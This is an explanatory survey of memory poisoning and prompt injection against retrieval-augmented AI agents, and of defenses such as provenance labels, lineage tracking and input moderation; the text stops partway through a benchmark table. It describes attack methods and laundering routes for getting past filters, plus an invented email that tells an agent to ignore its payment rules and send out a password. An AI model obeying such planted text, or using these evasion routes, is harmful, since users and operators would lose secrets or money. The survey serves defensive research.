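# Trust scoring for retrieval-augmented AI agents: moderating what comes in and weighting what is retrieved

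## How agents retrieve stored content and how attackers exploit it

A retrieval-augmented agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine, a mailbox or a company database, and adds passages from a store to its prompt before it answers or acts. The store may hold documents, such as manuals, news articles or a copy of Wikipedia. It may also hold the agent's own memory, which consists of facts about the user, summaries of past conversations and records of how the agent solved earlier tasks. "Memory entry" here means any item in the store, including a passage from a document. Retrieval gives a model knowledge missing from its training and lets it carry information from one session to the next.

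It also lets an outsider who gets an entry into the store affect answers that the agent gives weeks later to people who never saw that entry. In this attack, called memory poisoning, someone places false or harmful entries in a store so that an agent retrieves them in later sessions. It overlaps with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in the material a model reads, intending the model to follow it as an instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that an injected instruction must be in front of the model each time it is to work, whereas memory poisoning needs only one successful write. A poisoned entry also does not have to contain an instruction, because a plausible false fact is enough.

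Some defenses give each piece of content a trust score, usually a number from 0 to 1, and use it to decide what the agent blocks, stores or retrieves. Agents need such a score because of how retrieval works.

### Retrieval by similarity

When the system writes an entry, an encoder (a model separate from the one that answers) turns the text into a vector, a list of numbers that works like a set of coordinates. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a question arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector too, and the retriever compares that vector with those of the stored entries. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, write the comparison in a form equivalent to this:

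S(Q, T) = Sim(f(Q), g(T))

Here Q is the question, T is a stored text, and f and g are the encoders for questions and texts, which may be the same encoder. Sim is commonly cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The k texts with the highest scores go into the prompt, and the model uses them as context for its answer. k is small. The three agents that Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) attacked in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* retrieve 3, 4 or 5 entries per request.

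Agents that learn from their own past work often store each past request (the key) with its solution (the value). *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a set-up in which the retriever compares a new request only with the keys, then returns the values paired with the matching keys. The value is the part of an entry that can do harm, but it does not affect whether the entry is selected.

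Similarity scores do not measure an entry's truth, authorship or purpose, as an invented example shows. A clinic's assistant holds three entries, and its encoder produces vectors of two numbers. A patient asks which day the clinic closes early, and the question gets the vector (0.80, 0.60). The true entry, "The clinic closes early on Fridays", has the vector (0.96, 0.28) and scores 0.94. A false entry naming Tuesday has the vector (0.60, 0.80) and scores 0.96. An entry about the car park, at (0.00, 1.00), scores 0.60. The model receives both the true and the false entry if k is 2, but only the false one if k is 1. The two entries differ by one word, so a good encoder ought to place them close together.

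An attacker can write text to influence how it ranks in retrieval. Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a malicious text must meet. It must be similar enough to the target question to rank among the top k results (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer once it is in the prompt (the generation condition). An honest, relevant document meets the same conditions, except that it leads the model to the right answer, so a defense needs some other property to distinguish it from a malicious text.

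### Routes into the store

The easiest way to attack an agent's retrieval is to publish something that its document collection will later absorb, for instance by editing a Wikipedia page. Zou and colleagues assumed an attacker who cannot read the collection or query the language model. In the harder of their two settings, the attacker has no access to the retriever either. For each target question, they picked a wrong answer and added five malicious texts to a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. The system then gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the target questions. A large collection offers little protection because the five texts compete only with the passages closest to their target question.

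*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that PoisonedRAG works only when the retrieved texts include more poisoned texts than texts with the correct answer. The paper introduces CorruptRAG, an attack that needs only one poisoned text per question. Both results matter to a defense that treats agreement between entries as a sign of truth, because a single attacker may have written five entries that agree.

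Attacks that need direct access to the store are harder to carry out. AgentPoison (Chen et al.) assumes an attacker who can write a few entries into the store, which is realistic if an outside company hosts the memory or if the agent draws on a source that nobody checks. The attack also needs a trigger, a short string that must appear in the user's request. Requests containing the trigger retrieve the poisoned entries, while accuracy on other requests falls by only 0.74% on average. The abstract reports an average attack success rate above 80%, but this is close to the rate of successful retrieval (81.2%). The harmful end result, such as a collision for a driving agent, occurred in about 63% of tests. The abstract's claim that poisoned entries made up less than 0.1% of the store is true for the driving agent (20 of 23,000) but not for the health-records agent (2 of roughly 700, or nearly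 0.3%). The tested agents ran on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which are now several model generations old.

MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, requires only an ordinary user account. The attacker sends requests worded to mislead the agent, for example about which patient's record to open. The agent then writes the harmful entry to memory, because it stores its own reasoning as an example for later. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports MINJA's results as over 95% injection success and 70% attack success. Dong and colleagues report averages of 98.2% for injection success and 76.8% for attack success. Attack success ranged from 57.0% on one set of patient records to 98.9% for a shopping agent, and exceeded 70% in three of the six configurations.

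The MINJA attack was easier because all users shared one memory and that memory started almost empty, with four benign records for the health-records agent and none for the others. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of benign requests from 25 to 100, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of patient records but stayed above 80% on a second set of medical records and in the shopping task. Success fell much more steeply when Sunil and colleagues retested the attack on a memory that already held relevant legitimate entries.

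The remaining route is outside material that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool's output. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent measurements in *MemoryDojo*. They appended malicious text to one tool result in one session, let the agent continue with ordinary tasks, and tracked the text through five open-source memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the model. The table gives their results for text not tuned to the memory system, over runs of 3 to 35 sessions.

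| Memory system | Runs in which the poison entered memory | Later sessions that retrieved it | Later sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted | Runs with at least one such session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |

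Four of the five systems stored the poison nearly every time, so the differences between those four arose after storage. In one Graphiti run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the malicious text word for word, but retrieval returned only short extracted facts that left it out. Mem0 stored the poison less often, possibly because it uses a language model to extract facts from each session and loses some of the text. The protection is a by-product of how these systems compress and search, since none of them was screening for malice.

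Tuning the text to each memory system raised the share of affected runs to between 30% and 71%. In a separate set of longer runs, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with around 50 sessions of harmless conversation. The attack then had no later effect on Letta. It still affected the other four systems in 13% to 45% of runs, although the agent now followed the attacker's instructions in no more than about 5% of later sessions. The poison also spread, because an agent that acts on a poisoned entry may record what it did in a new entry that contains the same instruction. Deleting the original may therefore not be enough.

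### A case in deployed assistants

Companies are trying to plant entries in AI assistants' memory outside the laboratory, according to a February 10 post by Microsoft's Defender security researchers (Microsoft, 2026). Over 60 days, the researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that tried to do this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries. Most often, the prompt asked the assistant to remember the company as a trusted or authoritative source. The companies hid the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons, which open the reader's own assistant with the text already filled in. Every case involved a real business promoting itself, including one security vendor. Ready-made software for building such buttons was freely available.

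Microsoft counted attempts, and its post gives no figure for how many left an entry in an assistant's memory. Its demonstration of a stored entry uses a fictional site. The researchers say that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases they could no longer reproduce behavior that others had reported. The case therefore establishes motive and wide use but provides little evidence of harm. The technique still poses a problem for defenses because the text reaches the assistant through the user's own input box.

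### How a passing text becomes a stored entry

What an agent reads enters its memory only after a decision to write it. Dash and colleagues sort these decisions into four write channels, according to what triggers the write and what determines its content. They assume the attacker is an outsider who cannot directly access the memory, change the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or pose as the user.

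- **Explicit instruction.** Some input tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores what the instruction dictates.
- **System prompt.** The operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save useful information. Any incoming content can set off a write, and the model judges whether the content qualifies.
- **Compaction.** The agent condenses its history into memory when the context window fills up or a session ends. The summarizing prompt and the model together determine what survives.
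- **Experience to procedure.** The agent turns a completed task into a reusable skill, on its own judgment that the steps are worth repeating.

Dash and colleagues call the explicit instruction a direct write and the other three inferred writes. A filter can search the raw text for a command to remember something, but an inferred write may contain no such command. For example, an agent stores a document that describes a false network policy in plain administrative language because it looks like something the agent should know. Both agents they tested, OpenClaw and Hermes, stored malicious content through every channel each one had.

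The risk grows once the entry is stored. A language model receives its input as one stream of tokens and cannot reliably identify the source of each part. According to Dash and colleagues, current agents have no robust way to record an entry's origin and typically run no check between the decision to write and the write itself. When the agent retrieves the entry in a later session, the entry appears as part of the agent's own background knowledge. Even if a system recorded the origin, a summary of the entry can omit it. This is one form of laundering, which means making untrusted content look trusted.

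### Three meanings of trust, two places to act

Papers on these defenses use the word "trust" for at least three properties. The first is origin, meaning who supplied the content and through what channel. Dash and colleagues use this sense when they propose tracking the source of each entry and demoting entries from untrusted sources at retrieval. The second is how harmless the content looks. The trust score of Sunil and colleagues largely measures this, combining fixed rules, keyword matching and a language model's assessment. The third is a model's confidence that an entry is correct, which the model can output as a number or a program can calculate from the model's output probabilities.

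An entry can easily have one of these properties without the others. If the clinic's receptionist types Tuesday for Friday, the entry has an excellent source and harmless wording, but it is false. A stranger's web page may give the right day. The false network policy looks harmless but comes from a poor source. A model may be highly confident in a false entry because four other entries repeat it. A high score on one property is therefore weak evidence about the others, and a single score that blends all three can hide which one failed.

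A defense can act when the system writes an entry or when the agent retrieves it. At writing, the entry's origin is still known, and rejecting the entry prevents every later retrieval. Input moderation acts at this stage by scoring content before the agent uses or stores it, so it also protects the current session. But nobody knows yet which query will retrieve the entry or which other entries will be retrieved with it. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark, MemPoison, in which filters at writing admitted records that became harmful only when the agent retrieved them together or when a later event triggered them.

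A defense that runs at retrieval can compare an entry with the query and neighboring entries, but it may no longer have a record of where the entry came from, and it has to repeat the check for every request. Several of the detection methods listed in *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) work at this stage, for example by clustering the retrieved vectors and discarding a suspicious group. Dash and colleagues argue for checking entries when they are written, because a system can detect a false policy only by comparing it with what the agent is allowed to store. Sunil and colleagues put checks at both points.

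### The measures

Five measures recur in the evidence, and the following example illustrates them with invented counts. An assessor feeds an agent 1,000 items, 100 malicious and 900 benign. The detector flags 80 of the malicious items and 45 of the benign ones. Of the 20 malicious items it misses, 15 enter memory. The assessor then asks 100 questions, one aimed at each malicious item, and the agent gives the attacker's answer to 6. Of 200 ordinary questions, the agent answers 160 correctly without an attack and 152 under attack.

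| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of malicious items that the detector flags | 80 / 100 | 80% |
| False positive rate: share of benign items that it flags | 45 / 900 | 5% |
| Injection success rate: share of attempts that get into the store | 15 / 100 | 15% |
| Attack success rate: share of attempts that produce the attacker's answer or action | 6 / 100 | 6% |
| Utility retained: accuracy under attack as a share of accuracy without one | 152 / 160 | 95% |

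A detector's recall means little without its false positive rate. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag any input that might carry risk. On one health-records agent, it caught 123 of 135 malicious inputs, a recall of 91%, but also flagged 34 of 50 benign ones, a false positive rate of 68%. When attacks are rare, even a low false positive rate can produce many more false alarms than detections. If only 10 items in 10,000 were malicious, a hypothetical detector with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate would catch 8 of them and flag about 500 harmless ones.

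Papers use the same names for different quantities. Dash and colleagues define attack success as the share of attempts that write a malicious entry to memory, which is injection success in the table above. They measure later influence only among the cases in which that write succeeded; on the invented counts, doing the same would change 6 out of 100 to 6 out of 15, or 40%. Yang and colleagues use "attack success" only for the session in which the malicious text arrives and measure later sessions separately. Dong and colleagues count an injection as successful when the agent produces the intended reasoning in reply to an attack request. A reported "attack success below 10%" may therefore mean that the defense stopped the writing, the retrieval or the final act, and readers need the paper's definition to tell which.

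## Labeling each entry by its source

Origin is the easiest to record of the properties that papers call trust. When text arrives, the software around the model can record whether it came from the user's input box, a company database or a web page, without judging the text. The system has to assign this trust label when it stores the entry, while the origin is still known.

### Assigning the label

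Ordinary program code should assign the label, because an attacker can trick a language model into assigning the wrong one. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes a monitor that every write must pass through. It labels each write with one of four origins (user, trusted tool, agent or untrusted outside source) based only on the channel the write came through, not its text. The channel also needs authentication, because otherwise any program that reached the store could pass itself off as a trusted tool such as the payroll system. A tool can prove its identity with a certificate, an access token issued for that one service, or signed responses.

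Authentication identifies the channel a text came through, but the channel's owner did not always write the text. In the case Microsoft documented, a web button opened the reader's assistant with a company's prompt already filled in, so a label based on the channel would attribute the company's words to the user. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter rule, under which only text the user typed and exact values that someone has confirmed at a checkpoint are trusted. This rule would exclude the pre-filled prompt only if the interface can tell typed text from pre-filled text.

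Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents, shows what labels look like in released software. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, evaluates it as one of its builders. Aegis gives every entry a trust level and converts the level to a number for use in ranking:

| Trust level | Value |
|---|---|
| Untrusted | 0.0 |
| Unknown | 0.5 |
| Internal | 0.7 |
| Privileged | 0.85 |
| System | 1.0 |

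Karunanidhi calls the scale four-tier, although it has five values. Tool output, web content and writes from other agents count as untrusted. User turns and system configuration count as internal or privileged.

The value for "unknown" looks risky because an entry of unknown origin scores 0.5, while one known to come from the web scores 0.0. If a fault stripped the labels and the system then treated the entries as unknown, every web page in the store would gain trust. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, put "unknown" at the bottom of their scale, below outside content, and treat a missing label as unknown. That seems safer. When they removed 20% of the source information, no unauthorized actions got through, though only 81% of legitimate ones did.

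In Aegis, a writer may give an entry any trust level up to its own. For example, an agent with internal rights that saves a paragraph from a web page should mark it untrusted. An attacker gains little from lowering a label because this weakens only the attacker's own entry, though careless lowering can push useful entries down the results once labels affect ranking. If writers could claim a level above their own, every attacker would claim the highest and the labels would be worthless. However, the rule does not require the correct level, so an agent with internal rights can still save a web page's content as internal.

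Karunanidhi and Jiang et al. both point out that a source label is not evidence that an entry is true. Labels are easy to assign because nobody has to check any facts. A defense built on them can therefore limit what an agent does with an entry from an untrusted source, but it cannot establish whether the entry is true.

### What to store with the label

A label on its own is hard to check later. The table combines the main fields that Xu and colleagues keep with those in MemLineage (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a memory defense built around the history of each entry.

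| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Writer | Identifies the user, agent, tool or outside source that wrote the entry |
| Source and trust level | Records the channel and the label it earned |
| Hash of the source data | Gives a short fingerprint for matching the entry to its original |
| Time of writing | Places the entry before or after a known incident |
| Parent entries | Lists the stored items the model had in front of it when it wrote this one |
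| Transformation history | Records any summarizing or rewriting |
| Confirmation record | Shows which value or action a user approved |
| Digital signature | Exposes any later change to the signed fields |

In MemLineage, an entry's signature covers every other field, so nobody can change an external label to a trusted one without invalidating the signature. Ouyang and Hou measured about 0.2 milliseconds to write a signed entry and 0.08 milliseconds to check one, which is negligible compared with the time a language model call takes.

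These fields have to be stored outside the entry's text. Xu and colleagues asked the summarizing model to mention sources in the memory text, with no check when the agent later acted. In 30 synthetic attacks, the agent took the attacker's action 97% of the time with one small model's source-labeled memories, compared with 87% with ordinary summaries. With another model, the rate was 100% for both. An attacker can write "confirmed by the user" in the text, so the check before an action should read only the fields that the platform filled in.

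### How a web page loses its label

Louck describes three ways to launder an untrusted entry, which means making it look trusted. In a hypothetical case that illustrates all three, an agent researching a supplier reads a web page where an attacker has posted a false bank account number, and the system correctly stores the page as untrusted. Weeks later, the user asks the agent to pay the supplier's invoice.

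In between, the agent may have condensed its research into a note that includes the account number. The system labels the note as the agent's own work because it records who wrote the note but not what the agent had read. The original source label is therefore lost at this second write. A signature does not help, because it correctly identifies the agent as the author.

A trusted tool can have the same effect. Suppose the agent passes the page to the company's document tool, which extracts payment details and returns the false number. The system labels the output as trusted because the tool is authenticated, and loses the label of the page the number came from. Louck calls this a trusted-tool echo.

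An attacker can fake corroboration without changing any labels. If the attacker posts the same number on three more websites, all four copies enter the store as untrusted. But if the agent decides whether to pay using a rule that accepts a value because several entries contain it, the rule will count four copies by one author as four independent sources, regardless of their labels.

Xu and colleagues measured how often models launder outside content when they write memories, presenting it as the user's history, an established workflow or a confirmation. They tested six small open models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on tasks containing hostile outside content. The prompt asked for helpful memories and did not mention tracking sources. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against tool-using agents, the models laundered the content in 96% to 100% of memories.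 Far fewer memories led to immediate harm; one model laundered the content in 99% of memories, but only 8% of attacks produced the unauthorized action. The attack success rate can therefore be low even when most stored memories credit the wrong source. A current model with a better prompt might launder less.

### MemLineage: tracing an entry's parents

MemLineage deals with the summary route by linking each new entry to its parents. Every link has a weight w between 0 and 1, an estimate of how much the parent influenced the new entry. Trust runs from 0 (trusted) through 1 and 2 (derived from trusted or untrusted material) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse. A new entry c takes the worst level among the parents p whose weight exceeds a threshold τ:

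trust(c) = max over p of 1[w(p, c) > τ] × trust(p)

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A gate then blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on an entry at level 2 or 3. The agent's note about the supplier would inherit level 3 from the web page, so the gate would block the payment but still let the agent use the note to answer questions.

If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the formula gives 0 and the entry counts as fully trusted. Ouyang and Hou concede that an attacker who can keep every weight low defeats the scheme. Weights can also fall too low without an attack. In one of their schedules, the first summary gets a weight of 0.9 and each further summary gets 0.7 times the previous weight. The fifth weight is then 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, so with a threshold of 0.3 the label is lost.

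For their main results, Ouyang and Hou avoid this problem by giving every retrieved parent a weight of 1. MemLineage then stopped all three attacks they modeled, including one that worked through a summary, while signatures alone stopped only one. These results come from a scripted test with no language model, so they confirm little more than that the rules work as intended. In live tests with GPT-5.3-Codex, the agent took the attacker's action in 25% of 20 trials without a defense and in none with MemLineage. With GPT-5.4-mini, it did so in 20% of 10 trials without a defense and again in none with MemLineage. With GPT-5.2, it never took the attacker's action, even without a defense. Because there were so few trials, the zeros under MemLineage are compatible with true rates of up to 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

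Ouyang and Hou also report three ways to bypass their default settings: an entry saved with no recorded parent, an untrusted parent whose weight falls below the threshold, and a long chain of summaries. Stricter settings blocked all three. One of these settings refuses any sensitive action based on an entry without parents, and it also blocked a legitimate instruction that the user had stored directly.

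### Louck's remedy

Louck's construction, TMA-NM, does not use the weights. The monitor fixes each entry's origin when the entry is written, and that origin determines what the entry may support. Entries from the user or a trusted tool can support an action. The agent's own notes can inform an answer, and untrusted entries cannot authorize anything. Anything the agent derives from other material takes the lowest trust among its inputs, even if the new wording looks harmless, so the note about the supplier stays untrusted.

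Tools follow the same rule. The monitor needs to see only what the agent passed to a tool, not the tool's inner workings. The output counts as trusted if the tool is on an approved list and every input was trusted. The document tool that read the attacker's page would therefore return an untrusted account number.

This rule spreads distrust quickly, because one web page among the inputs taints the whole summary, including the parts that are true and useful. Louck therefore provides a way for an untrusted value to regain authority. When the agent proposes a consequential action, such as a payment, a change of settings or the sending of data, the monitor works through these steps:

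1. Identify the value that matters for security, here the account number.
2. If no untrusted entry is behind that value, allow the action.
3. If at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, allow the action.
4. If the user has freshly authorized this exact action, allow it and cancel the authorization so that nobody can reuse it.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

Two sources count as independent only if they have separate cryptographic identities, separate administrators and no shared upstream data. A supplier register and the bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from one vendor would not. The attacker's four web pages do not count because none is a trusted source. In Louck's tests, removing the confirmation step left attack success at zero but lowered the agent's task success rate from 96% to 77%.

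Louck also used three models to test what happens when an attacker controls some of the trusted sources. No attacks succeeded when the attacker controlled one source, but 67% succeeded with two independent sources. Requiring three confirmations brought that rate back to zero. When the two sources shared an administrative domain, a simple count of sources let attacks through just as often, but the monitor counted the two as one source and blocked the attacks.

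The user's authorization covers one tool, value and amount, and it expires after a single use. Jiang and colleagues chose a looser rule. Once a user confirms a value for a tool, it can go to that tool again without another prompt, even in a different task or at a later date. Users see fewer prompts, but a mistaken approval does damage for longer.

### The theorems and what they assume

Louck backs the construction with three theorems about a simplified model of memory. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement of two confirmations. A program called TLC checked each theorem by working through the model's reachable states. A state is insecure if an untrusted entry has authorized a consequential action without the confirmations or the user's authorization. In words, the theorems are:

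- **Insufficiency.** If a gate decides from an entry's content, or from a derivation link that can be worked out from the content, an attacker can reach an insecure state. TLC's example takes three steps: write an untrusted entry, paraphrase it, act on it.
- **Necessity.** If the system does not fix origin at writing, an attacker can reach an insecure state.
- **Sufficiency.** If the system fixes origin at writing and applies the confirmation rule, none of the 3,270 reachable states is insecure.

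To extend the sufficiency result beyond just three slots, Louck used TLC to confirm that no single step leads from a safe state to an unsafe one, then argued by hand that the number of slots and sessions makes no difference. Louck acknowledges that a full mechanical proof for memories of any size remains to be done. Jiang and colleagues went further for their own design, using the Lean 4 proof checker to prove it for interactions of any length, though at publication they offered the proof files only on request.

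The assumptions in Louck's model matter more than its size. In the model, paraphrasing changes an entry's content and links but never its origin, and the condition for acting is the same as the definition of security, so the rule is sufficient almost by construction. The theorem shows that the rule is enough if each entry keeps its correct origin. The hard engineering problem is preserving that origin when a language model writes a new note from ten different sources, and Louck's model assumes this problem is solved.

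The insufficiency theorem may also cover fewer defenses than Louck suggests. MemLineage, in its main setting, takes its links from a record of what the agent retrieved, and rewording an entry does not change that record.

### The benchmark

Louck tested the remedy on a purpose-built benchmark with eight models from six companies, including GPT-5-chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind the current frontier. Each model faced a direct attack 24 times and each laundering route 24 times. The table gives pooled results, and its last column counts actions that rest only on an untrusted source and should wait for the user.

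| Defense | Direct attacks that succeed | Laundering attacks that succeed | Confirmed legitimate actions allowed | Unconfirmed actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust score | 0% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| Lineage (tracing parents) | 0% | 47% | 100% | 0% |
| Tracking within one session | 84% | 68% | 100% | 100% |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Louck represented each rival by a fixed rule in the style of published systems, so the trust-score row does not measure a working scorer. The trust-score rule allows an action if any supporting entry looks harmless or if at least two entries state the same value. It stops every direct attack, but against laundering its 68% equals the result with no defense. By definition, an attacker can get past the rule by planting entries that agree with each other or by rewriting an entry to look harmless.

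Louck's other tests used a real scorer, a language model that judged whether each memory was malicious, and it did better. In a test with three models, the judge rated entries from 0 to 100, and the system blocked those above a threshold. Laundering succeeded in 55.6% of attempts at the loosest threshold and in 25.9% at a threshold of 75, with every legitimate action still going through. Cutting laundering to 3.7% meant blocking two thirds of the legitimate actions. In this small test (81 attacks and 27 legitimate actions), no threshold eliminated laundering while leaving the agent useful.

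The judge also took part in two wider studies over all eight models, which were not limited to laundering.

| Attacks | No defense | Language-model judge | TMA-NM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louck's own scenarios, openly worded or disguised | 31.2% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Four published attacks, pooled | 38.2% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Trojan Hippo (one of the four, which steals data) | 78% | 44% | 0% |

Results varied widely around these averages. In the first study, the judge flagged nothing when the model was GPT-5-chat, so attacks succeeded as often as they did with no defense.

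The lineage row probably understates how well MemLineage can stop attacks that pass through summaries. Louck's rule assumes that summarizing breaks the link to the web page, and it treats entries without a link as trusted. MemLineage has the same fallback, but at its main setting the retrieved page remains a parent of the summary. When Louck made the rule refuse entries with no clear link, the success rate of attacks through summaries fell from 78% to zero. The rate through tool echoes stayed at 74%, which makes the echo result the stronger evidence against lineage. The stricter rule also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

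No attacks succeeded against TMA-NM in more realistic settings either. In 128 episodes where the agent worked through several steps with tools, attacks succeeded 61.7% of the time without the defense and never with it. In 96 episodes on Mem0, a production memory system that rewrites what it stores, the rates were 50% and zero. The defense still worked there because the monitor keeps its record of origins outside Mem0. Legitimate actions went through equally often with and without the defense.

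However, a zero from a fixed rule is weaker evidence than a zero from a detector. TMA-NM refuses any unconfirmed value that comes from an untrusted entry, so the result hardly depends on the model or the attacker's wording once the labels are correct, and the benchmark supplied correct labels. The study of Louck's own scenarios also used text matching to identify which memory had supplied a value, and Louck acknowledges that an attacker could evade the match by disguising the value.

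### Wrong labels and false answers

All of these guarantees assume correct labels at entry. Karunanidhi makes the same assumption for Aegis and cites Louck's argument as a reason to doubt it. Xu and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels, using a gate much like Louck's that also assigns derived claims the lowest trust among their sources. With correct labels, no unauthorized action passed. When they forged 10% of the user confirmations, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, and when they marked 10% of risky actions as less risky, 11.2% succeeded. Attack success rose roughly in step with the labeling errors, and the gate had no other defense against them.

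Louck built both the defense and the benchmark, and nobody appears to have published an independent rerun of either. The closest outside support is similar results from two teams testing their own related designs. Xu and colleagues recorded no unauthorized actions under correct labels, and Jiang and colleagues recorded no successful attacks on the Trojan Hippo benchmark. The case for fixing each entry's origin when it is written looks good, but the exact zeros should carry little weight until someone with no stake in the design attacks it.

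Louck's guarantee for TMA-NM covers the agent's actions but not its answers. An untrusted entry can still shape what the agent tells the user, although the system shows where the information came from. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defense tested, including TMA-NM. Karunanidhi's attack on Aegis consists entirely of attempts to corrupt answers, for example with a stored claim that the user has 15 Spotify playlists when the true number is 20. In the supplier example, the monitor would block the payment to the false account, but a user who asked the agent for the account number and made the transfer by hand could still pay the attacker.

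## Scoring incoming content for malice

Items that arrive by the same route get the same trust label, even if one is malicious. For example, a company's email agent receives real and fraudulent invoices through one inbox. Input moderation is meant to tell them apart by scoring their text for signs of malice, and it blocks or flags items that score too high.

### From format checks to a model judge

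Moderation systems often run several detectors in sequence, starting with those that need the least computation. An invented example illustrates what each can do. An agent that pays a supplier's invoices receives an email that looks like a late-payment reminder. Halfway down, the email contains an instruction to ignore the agent's payment rules and send the accounts system password to an outside address.

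The first stage checks an item's form, not its meaning. In Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi helped to build, this stage checks the item's length, its character encoding, and the number and nesting depth of its metadata fields. These checks need almost no computation and stop input that could break the software. The email is well formed, so it passes.

The next check uses fixed patterns, usually regular expressions, which are templates that match strings of a given shape. Aegis has two sets of patterns. The first is meant to keep the agent from storing secrets, and looks for passwords, access keys, payment card numbers and other secrets or personal data. Aegis also tests possible card numbers with the Luhn checksum, an arithmetic rule that real card numbers satisfy and nine out of ten random numbers fail. The second set looks for typical injection phrases, which override earlier instructions,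 give the model a new role or ask it to send data out. Format checks and both sets of patterns together take tens of microseconds per item. The injection patterns stop the email only if its malicious instruction uses a phrase they cover, so an attacker can often get past them by rewording it.

A filter can tolerate some rewording by comparing meaning instead of strings. Ramakrishnan and Balaji (2025), in *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, convert each retrieved passage p to a vector and compute

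score(p) = α × (distance to the nearest known benign passage) − β × (distance to the nearest known attack)

where α and β are adjustable weights. A passage scores high if it is unlike the benign examples and close to an attack. With some keyword matching added, this filter took 23 milliseconds per retrieval and flagged 8.2% of benign passages, many of them technical documents that describe commands. It cut the success of crude attacks by 78% but of the most sophisticated ones by only 42%. The tests used models from 2023 and fixed attacks, so the gap between the two figures is more informative than either figure.

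A trained classifier is a small language model that has learned from labeled examples of attacks and harmless text to estimate the probability that a new text is an attack. ProtectAI's detector, for example, is a version of Microsoft's text model DeBERTa. Karunanidhi measured roughly 200 milliseconds per item for detectors of this type on an ordinary processor. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) reports 16 milliseconds for ProtectAI's detector, presumably on faster hardware. A classifier has a fair chance of catching the email even in new wording if its training data included similar attacks.

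Classifiers do worse on unfamiliar material. Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, trained four classifiers and tested each on held-out items from the training datasets, then on datasets not used in training. Recall fell from 96% to 91% for DeBERTa, from 92% to 75% for BERT, from 86% to 76% for GPT-2, and from 62% to 40% for a simple model based only on individual words. DeBERTa's false positive rate, calculated from the published recall and precision, also rose from about 0.4% to 2.9%. Most of the attacks were jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model break its own safety rules, so the drop is more relevant here than the absolute figures.

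The last stage uses a general-purpose language model to judge whether the text is an attack. This judge can recognize the order in the email however the attacker phrases it, but it is slow. Li and Liu measured 7.9 seconds per item for GPT-4o in 2024, about 500 times as long as a classifier. Aegis therefore calls its judge only if the entry comes from an untrusted or unknown source, other agents will be able to read it, or the injection patterns flagged it without blocking it. If the judge's confidence is 0.8 or higher, Aegis rejects the entry. At lower confidence, it may add a flag but still stores the entry.

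A judge's results depend heavily on what it is asked. Zizzo and colleagues first counted every refusal by Vicuna-13B, a 2023 model, as a detection, which gave a recall of 64% and a false positive rate of about 5%. Adding a moderation prompt raised recall to 85%, but it also raised the false positive rate to about 36% (both false positive rates are calculated from the published figures). The GPT-4o detector that Dong and colleagues tried, which was told to flag anything risky, also produced many false positives. The judge also has to read the attacker's text, so an instruction in that text may manipulate the judge.

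### The Aegis screening benchmark

Karunanidhi published the most useful comparison of these methods in August 2026. The benchmark treats each detector as a function that either flags or allows a text, and it uses five collections of text.

| Corpus | Content | Malicious | Benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepset/prompt-injections | Direct injections, with benign prompts mixed in | 263 | 399 |
| InjecAgent | Indirect injections, of the kind an agent meets in a tool's output | 250 | 0 |
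| Dolly-15k | Ordinary requests to a model | 0 | 750 |
| Synthetic memory entries | Entries built from templates to resemble what agents save | 0 | 750 |
| NotInject | Harmless sentences that contain words common in attacks | 0 | 339 |

The ten systems were a control with no protection, a simple regex baseline, three trained detectors, two language models used as judges, and three versions of Aegis (one without a judge and one with each of the two judge models). The table leaves out the control, the version of Aegis without a judge, and LLM Guard, a trained detector also built on DeBERTa that scored almost exactly the same as ProtectAI's.

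| System | Recall, direct injection | Recall, indirect injection | False positives, NotInject | False positives, Dolly | False positives, synthetic entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regex baseline | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
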